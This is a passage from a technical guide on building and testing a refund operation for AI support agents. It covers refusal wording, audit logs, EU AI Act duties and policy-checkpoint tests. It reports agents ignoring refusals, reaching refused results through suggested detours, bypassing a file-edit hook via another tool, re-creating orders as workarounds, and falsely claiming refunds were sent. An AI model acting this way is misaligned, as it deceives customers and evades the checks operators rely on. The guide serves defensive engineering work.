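For the agents that paid attention to the refusal, a clear reply worked much better than a warning, and adding a permitted way to finish helped further. The explanation also cut their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored every version and answered from memory. This was sometimes reasonable, as they were right on 39% of the questions without having seen any supporting passage. A sentence in their general instructions raised abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%, compared with 3.2% for the tool's explained refusal. The shop should put its rule about refusals in the agent's instructions as well as in the replies.

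Because searching changes nothing, this study can't show whether an agent would look for another way to issue a refund. An agent can ignore a refused search and answer from memory, but it can't issue a refund that the application blocks. The risk that carries over to refunds is that the agent falsely tells the customer the money is on its way. The tool's refusals also meant that nothing had been found, so they were more like "not available" than a rule against the action.

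GPT-6 Astra followed error messages too literally, and Sonnet 5.5 hardly followed them at all. The tasks were too different to tell whether the models or the situations caused this, so developers have to test the wording of their error messages on the model they use.

### Helpful errors and firm refusals

Anthropic recommends error messages that describe specific improvements the agent can make, instead of opaque codes. This is good advice for invalid input and faults, where the aim is for the agent to succeed, but after a refusal the agent should stop. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian et al., 2026) found that attaching recovery advice to refusals makes agents more likely to reach the refused result.

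The conflict can arise unintentionally, for example if developers use the same code to add a helpful suggestion to every error. The shop's developers should write refusals separately, and a reviewer should check that none of them suggests another route to the money.

Joshi (2026) warns in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. Joshi recommends that a refusal identify the person or rule behind it, state that the action did not happen and, for strict rules, forbid workarounds. This advice comes mainly from building one host, and Joshi tested that the refusals contain this information but not how models respond to it. A refusal message can discourage another attempt but can't prevent one, so the application still has to enforce the rule.

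Telling an agent which requirement it hasn't met can help it comply. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared bare denials with denials that named the unmet requirement, such as looking up the user or getting a confirmation first. With the requirement named, blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later completed by satisfying the rule, rather than getting around it, rose slightly, from 5.5% to 9.1%.

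A refusal can therefore include what would make the requested action permissible, but it shouldn't suggest another action that produces the same result. In the lamp example, the refusal includes the limit (only orders in the customer's own account) and a legitimate way to ask for an exception, much like the Ask mode in Sharma and Grossman's AC4A.

Helpful details can also reveal too much. In Model Context Protocol's example, an agent asks for a note that doesn't exist and gets a list of the notes that do. If the shop did this with orders, a customer who made up an order number would get a list of other people's orders. The shop can safely list the items in the customer's own order. The refusal for the lamp is true whether order 6203 belongs to a stranger or doesn't exist, and the application should use it in both cases.

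The agent should be told when a request is still waiting for approval, so that it doesn't mistake the delay for a refusal. For example, the employee who has to approve the $300 for the espresso machine may have gone home. Joshi describes a host that shut down while a request was open and recorded it as cancelled, which the agent then took for a refusal. If this happened at the shop, the customer would hear that the claim had been rejected when nobody had looked at it.

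### When the operation is missing

The developers could easily write the gift card reply because they knew about the gap. If an agent calls `refund_shipping`, which doesn't exist, there is no code to handle the call, so the server returns "Unknown tool", which the host may not pass on to the model. The shop's host should catch this error, record the name and values the agent tried, and give the model a `not_available` reply, much as Zhao and colleagues' software did with invented calls.

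A good reply about a missing operation makes clear whether the developers already know it is missing or the host has just recorded it. Without this, the agent may try several other names for the same operation. The reply shouldn't imply that anyone will build the operation, because the agent might promise it to the customer. If the operation exists but somebody has deliberately withheld it from this agent, the host should send a refusal. Otherwise the developers may find it in their list of missing operations and add it by mistake.

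The reply should also offer a handover to a person, and Xu and Wu's results suggest making the handover an operation the agent can call. The shop's `hand_to_employee` takes the customer's request, the order, the code of the failed call, what the agent has already done and what it has told the customer. The employee then doesn't have to start over or check whether the $18 has been sent. The result includes a case number and an expected response time so the agent doesn't invent them. If the handover fails, the agent needs an email address or phone number to give the customer.

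Finally, the agent has to tell the customer what it did not do. The AgentAbstain results showed that agents often don't do this unprompted. For failed lookups, Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line marking the lookup as "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A few answers still marked the lookup correctly but then gave a false explanation.

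The shop could require a similar line about the refund. The host would compare it with the application's code and remove it before the customer sees the message. If the customer with the gift card had also asked for a new delivery address, the rest could read:

> I've changed your delivery address. I couldn't refund the $18 for the mug, because our system can't return money to a gift card. I've passed this to a colleague, who can issue a new card and will email you by tomorrow evening.

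## Logging calls and testing the controls

Two weeks after the refund, the customer writes that the $18 never arrived. The conversation shows only that the agent said it had sent the money, and some agents say so even when they haven't. The employee who takes the case needs a log record of who asked for what, what the application decided and what happened.

### The record of one refund

For the mug, the record could look like this:

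| Field | The $18 refund | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 2026, 10:00:02 | The application's clock |
| User | Customer 2210 | The customer's login |
| Agent and version | Support agent 3.2 | The agent's credential, and the host for the version |
| Operation and version | `refund_order_item` 1.1 | The application |
| Checked inputs | `ord_5127`, `item_0342`, 1800 cents, `arrived_broken`, order version 7, `execute` true | The call, after validation |
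| Rule applied | Refund policy 4, "at most $100 in 30 days", total so far $18 | The application |
| Decision | Allow | The application |
| Approver | None required | The application |
| Effect | $18 returned to the card, mug marked as refunded, order now at version 8, email sent | The application and the payment service |
| Result | "Refunded", refund number 8841 | The application |
| Linking identifiers | One for the whole conversation, one for this call, and the idempotency key | The host |

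The operation is at version 1.1 because the developers raised the schema's maximum refund from $100 to $500. "Support agent 3.2" should refer to one combination of model, instructions and host, since changing any of them can change what the agent does.

The log needs separate fields for a call's effect and its result because the two can differ. When a retry paid a customer twice, the effect was $36, but the result of the first call was a timeout. An employee who could see only the results would have missed the mistake.

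The application should log everything down to the approver before it contacts the payment service, then log the effect and the result in a second entry with the same identifiers. If it crashes in between, the second entry will be missing, and the developers will know which refund to look up with the payment service. If the application can't write the first entry, it shouldn't issue the refund.

The linking identifier lets the employee follow the refund from the customer's message to the payment. The July version of MCP standardized the names of the fields that carry such an identifier with each call. According to Model Context Protocol, one trace can now cover the host, the server and whatever the server calls next.

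The application has to write the record because the agent sees only the reply to its call and can misreport even that. A customer might also persuade the agent to write something false. The application can confirm that the order contains a mug and that the customer paid $18 for it, but it can't confirm the reason, `arrived_broken`. The record should mark that reason as a claim because it comes from the customer, through the agent.

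The approver field for the $300 espresso machine needs more than an employee's name. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poorly exercised oversight. The shop could also record which plan the employee saw, when it appeared and when they answered. If most approvals take two seconds, employees probably aren't reviewing the plans carefully, which a list of names wouldn't reveal.

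### Refused calls and reported gaps

The application should also write a record when it refuses the $25 refund for the stranger's lamp. One such refusal is probably a typing error or a gift, but thirty in an evening, each for a different order number, suggest that somebody is guessing order numbers. A log of successful refunds would not show this pattern. Refusals also reveal rules that are too strict. If many customers are refused on day 61 after shipping, the shop may want to reconsider its 60-day limit.

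The log should also include requests that the application can't fulfil, such as the refund to a gift card, because they help the developers decide what to build next. These requests need different codes from refusals and faults, or a week of faults at the payment service could look like demand for a new operation.

Some of these records have to come from the host, because the application never receives a call if the host blocks it or finds that the operation doesn't exist. The host should send its own entry for each of these calls to the same log, with the same linking identifier.

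### Personal data and tampering

A log detailed enough to settle disputes also contains information about customers. The refund record needs a customer number but no name, address, card number or complaint text. The complaint may mention an illness or a divorce, so it stays in the conversation, which fewer people need to read and the shop can delete sooner. Reports of missing operations need extra care because agents write them in free text and may quote the customer. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for AI also leave content out unless a developer opts in, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models.

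Records also have to be hard to change, at least without anyone noticing. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code computed from its own content and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, ‖ joins the two, and H is a function whose output changes completely if any part of its input changes. If somebody later edits the mug's record from $18 to $180, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it.

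Someone with full control of the database can still get around a hash chain by editing an entry and recomputing the codes from that point on, or by deleting the newest entries. The shop can guard against both by sending the latest code every hour to a place that its database administrators can't change. A chain also can't reveal a refund that was never logged, so the shop should compare its log each day with the payment service's list of refunds and investigate any that are missing from the log.

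The chain also makes deletion awkward, because removing one customer's entries breaks it. The shop should therefore keep names and contact details out of the log, in a separate table keyed by customer number. When it deletes an account, it removes that customer's row from the table and leaves the chain intact. The agent's credential should not let it read or change the log.

### Standards and legal duties

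No finished standard covers all of this yet. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are the closest to common practice, and they include names for tool calls and MCP. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still lists them as in "Development", as did Greptime (2026), a database company, in May. They keep changing. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.39 added MCP, and the project has since moved the MCP field names to a separate collection.

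The shop can adopt the names, as long as it records which version it used. But it shouldn't rely on monitoring data as its record of refunds, because monitoring systems often keep only a sample of what they receive. MCP's logging feature isn't a good foundation either, because the July version deprecated it and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured data. The feature can't be removed before July 2027, though.

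ISO/IEC 24970 will define requirements and an information model for event logs in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. It covers, among other things, how to choose which events to log and what to tell the companies that use a system, according to the German engineering association VDE. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that neither text was finished.

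The European one matters legally because a company that follows a harmonized standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the EU's AI Act. The only harmonized standard for the Act to appear by October 2026 concerns quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't apply yet. *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the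 date is August 2, 2028.

A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but an agent that decides which customers may pay in installments could well be. The Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for companies that provide such systems, and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* lists the same minimum for companies that use them. Data protection law can override the period for providers. The Act lists the data to record only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute advises choosing the data based on a risk assessment and the system's purpose.

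For now, the shop's duties come mostly from accounting and data protection laws, which vary by country. Its log should satisfy those laws, and the table above is a reasonable start on complying with the AI Act if it ever applies.

### One policy at four checkpoints

A log also helps test whether the rules work. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) used Oathpost, a system Shaw built, to test whether one written policy has the same meaning wherever a company checks it. Oathpost can intercept an agent's call in the agent's own code, at a gateway in front of an MCP server, at a network proxy, or in a hook (a small program that a coding agent runs before each call). All four send the call to the same decision service, which evaluates the policy and writes a record before it responds.

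Shaw counts two things as failures. A policy bypass is an action that runs although the policy denies it. An unrecorded action is one that runs or is refused without any record of the decision.

The tests replayed 180 cases that come with Oathpost and 1,360 that a program generated from unusual inputs, such as odd spellings of addresses. Shaw used the check in the agent's own code as the baseline and compared the other three with it:

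| Where the check sits | Cases with the same outcome | Different outcome | No decision | Cases it could not carry | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | Baseline | – | – | – | 39.5 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | 0 | 1,195 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 0 | 367 | 54.7 ms |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 0 | 5 | 1,188 | 43.9 ms |

Whenever a checkpoint could send a case to the decision service, the decision, the reasons and the record matched the baseline. The same service made all the decisions, so this match is not very surprising. The comparison mainly tested the code that translates each call into a request to that service.

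The five cases without a decision exposed a defect. The hook's own preliminary check wrongly rejected one type of valid input, so the call never reached the policy and no decision was recorded. If the company had set Oathpost to refuse calls when no decision was available, the hook refused the call. Under the default setting, the hook didn't stop the call and only increased a counter of missing evidence. The call would then have run if the coding agent's own permissions allowed it, though Shaw didn't test this. None of the human-written cases contained this type of input.

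The shop can avoid the worse outcome by refusing any refund if its policy check doesn't return an answer. It should also look for other checks that run before the policy, such as a limit on message size, and make sure they write records too.

The many cases that a checkpoint could not carry may matter more to most companies than the defect. A policy can use only the information that reaches it. Much of the shortfall came from Shaw's test setup (878 cases for the gateway and 857 for the hook), but any real system set up the same way would have the same problem. If a rule restricts where a call may go and the gateway doesn't pass on the destination, Oathpost treats the rule as not applicable and allows the call. At the shop, a refund call that arrives without a customer number should fail the ownership check instead of skipping it.

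Shaw then broke the checkpoints on purpose to see whether the tests would detect the faults. They flagged all 2,660 combinations of a case and a fault that could change something. In 217 of these, a checkpoint had lost the call's inputs before they reached the policy. The decision stayed the same in 97 of those 217, and the tests caught the loss only because they compared the recorded request with the original call. This is good evidence for keeping both at the shop, because a lost field does no visible harm until somebody writes a rule that depends on it.

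Small random changes to the source code were harder to catch. Of 149 changes to the checkpoints' code, 73 went unnoticed, although some made no difference to how the code behaves. Oathpost also evaluates every policy with two separate programs and refuses to decide when they disagree about which rules fail. The two programs disagreed on at least one case for 66% of the changes that loaded. But five changes to code that both programs share made them give the same wrong answer, and only an expected result written by a person exposed those changes.

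All of this concerns one unreleased system whose builder also wrote the tests, so the results don't show how often other products fail. The method is easy to copy, though, and is as suitable for testing the shop's four routes to a refund (the support agent, the staff screen, `cancel_order` and any agent from another company) as for testing Oathpost's four checkpoints.

### Testing each rule

Before release, the developers should test every rule with one call that just satisfies it and one that just breaks it. These tests don't need a model because they send calls straight to the application, which is connected to a test version of the payment service.

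| Rule | Call that should go through | Call that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The mug in the customer's own order | The lamp in somebody else's order: refuse |
| 30-day total | $18 after $82.00 in earlier refunds | $18 after $82.01: ask an employee |
| Time since shipping | The order shipped 60 days ago | It shipped 61 days ago: refuse |
| Caller | The support agent | The newsletter agent: refuse |
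| Approval | The $300 plan that an employee approved | $340 with the approval for $300: refuse |
| Retry | A new key: one payment | The same key again: the first result and no second payment |

Each test should check the decision, the number of payments and the log record. The developers can then use Shaw's method of deleting one rule at a time and rerunning the tests. If all the tests still pass without the ownership rule, no test covers that rule.

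The same limits need testing on every route the agent could use to move money. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Markus Eisele describes a hook he wrote to keep a coding agent away from an application's settings. It was meant to check the path of every file before an edit. The agent correctly made the edits he had asked for, but none of them went through the hook, because he had attached it to the tool `write_file` and the agent had used `apply_diff`.

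After Eisele added the other editing tools, the hook blocked an edit it should have allowed because the path wasn't in the documented field. A test with only forbidden edits would have passed despite this fault. Shell commands could still change files without going through the hook, which he accepted for an experiment.

### Testing with agents

Testing the rules doesn't show whether an agent will understand the new operation. To test this, Anthropic recommends giving agents realistic tasks whose outcomes a program or another model can verify. In a strong task from its guide, a customer was charged three times for one purchase, and the agent must find the relevant log entries and work out whether the problem affected anyone else. The weak version provides the words and customer number to search for, so the agent has nothing to work out.

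For the shop, "refund `item_0342` in `ord_5127`" would be a weak task. In a better one, a customer writes that something in last week's parcel arrived broken, that the blanket is lovely, and that they have moved house. The agent must find the order, ask or work out which item broke, refund it and update the address. A program then checks that the payment service received one request for $18 and that the new address is correct.

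Anthropic warns against checks that are too strict, such as one that rejects a correct answer because of its punctuation. Developers may list the tools they expect an agent to use, but a task can often be done in several valid ways. The shop should accept different steps but, because money is involved, check their effects strictly. Its program should also check that the order is still active, the stock count hasn't changed and the customer has paid nothing new. An agent that cancels and re-creates the order would then fail even if the customer ended up with the right amount.

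Anthropic also recommends recording the number of calls, the time and text they use, and the errors. Many errors about invalid values suggest that the description or the schema is unclear. Developers should also read the transcripts and note what the agents leave out, because an agent's own account of its difficulties may be incomplete. They should set aside some tasks and not look at them while revising the description, which may otherwise work only for the examples they had in mind. In Anthropic's tests on such tasks, revisions made with Claude's help did better than even the tools its researchers had written by hand.

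Some tasks should come in pairs, as in AgentAbstain:

| The agent should call `refund_order_item` | The agent should not |
|---|---|
| The mug arrived broken | The customer no longer likes the mug, so the agent starts a return |
| The customer paid by card | The customer paid with a gift card, so the agent hands over the case |
| The mug is in an order that has shipped | The order is still in the warehouse and the customer wants to cancel all of it |
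| The operation is on the agent's list | The developers have removed it for the test, so the agent says that it can't make the refund |

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one run of each task isn't enough. If an agent makes a certain mistake with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, that is about 5%, so a hundred runs without a mistake don't rule out a 3% error rate. That rate may be tolerable for unnecessary handovers, but it would be too high for payments to strangers. The application therefore has to enforce the ownership rule whatever the agent does.

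### Running as the real agent

A new operation can pass all these tests and still never be used. Saxton (2026), in *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, describes a home lab where this nearly happened. Saxton had built a new search tool for a group of agents and planned to compare it with the old one over two weeks. Every agent's instructions listed the new tool as the preferred one, and it returned correct answers when Saxton called it directly.

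On the first day, Saxton ran one job the way the agents normally ran, on a schedule and with only a scheduled job's permissions. The agent tried to use the new tool, but the permission check blocked it. The tool was missing from every allow list because Saxton had added the other tools as they were built and had forgotten this one, which was finished last. The direct call had worked because it bypassed the permission check.

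Adding one line fixed the problem. Without that run, the trial would have looked fine, because the instructions also named the old search tool as a fallback and the agents were allowed to use it. Every agent would have tried the new tool, been refused and used the old one, so after two weeks Saxton would have compared the old tool with itself. The refusals would have appeared only as a line in transcripts that nobody reads when the output is good.

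The support agent has a fallback too. If the developers forget to grant it `refunds:create`, it will try the refund, be refused and hand the case to an employee. The customer still gets the $18, so nobody complains and the shop concludes that the new operation works. To rule this out, at least one test has to start the support agent the way the shop does, with its real credential and a customer's login, and then check for a record of a successful `refund_order_item` call. Saxton warns that an interactive session, a scheduled job and an agent started by another agent can each have different permissions, so passing the test in one doesn't show that the others work.

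A cautious shop could start with previews. For the first two weeks, the agent calls `refund_order_item` with `execute` left false and an employee makes the actual refund, so the shop can compare the preview with what the employee did. Oathpost has an observe mode for similar trials, but it lets every action proceed and only records what the policy would have decided. That is useful for testing a new rule on harmless actions, but with refunds the shop would pay out everything the rule was supposed to stop.

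### After release

The developers added the operation to replace workarounds, so they should check whether the workarounds have declined. They can find the old one fairly easily in the log by looking for a cancellation of an order that had already shipped, followed within a day by a new order from the same customer for most of the same goods. The shop should count these pairs per broken-item complaint, because the number of complaints varies with the number of orders.

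Suppose 40 customers each reported one broken item in the month before release, and the agent cancelled and re-created the order for six of them. In the month after, it did so for one of 40. The rate fell from 15% to 2.5%, but a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. If the rates stay the same for three months, chance becomes a very unlikely explanation. A new model might also cause a drop, so it helps not to change the model in the same month. The shop should also watch its total refunds, since easier refunds may attract claims customers wouldn't have made before.

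The next step is to remove the permissions that the new operation has made unnecessary. The support agent still needs `cancel_order` for orders in the warehouse, but the application can now refuse it for shipped ones. If the agent had an employee's login for the staff screen, the shop should withdraw it, because leaving an unneeded credential in place would preserve the conditions that led to the PocketOS deletion. Before deleting a credential, the developers can check the log for anything else that uses it, then disable it for a week in case the log is incomplete.

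Once the application blocks the old workaround, the number of completed workarounds will always be zero, so the developers should count refused attempts instead. If the agent keeps trying to cancel shipped orders, it may be failing to recognize when to use the new operation, or customers may need something that the operation doesn't cover.

Each later version of an operation needs the same tests, and so does any change to the model, the host or the agent's instructions. When a change would break existing callers, the old and new versions have to run side by side for a while. MCP's policy allows at least twelve months between deprecating one of its own features and removing it, because thousands of companies have to adapt. A shop that runs its own host can move much faster, because it only has to wait for stored copies of the old list of operations to expire and for open approvals to finish.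 If other companies' agents use the operation, the version field in the log shows who still calls the old version.

Developers should eventually remove operations that nobody uses, but an operation with no calls may still be needed. A recall operation might be needed only once a year, and then urgently. The agents might also have lost permission to use the operation, as in Saxton's trial, so developers should run it once as the real agent before they conclude that nobody wants it. After removing an operation, they should keep its schema and description with the log, because an employee looking into an old refund will need them to work out what the agent asked for and what the fields meant at the time.
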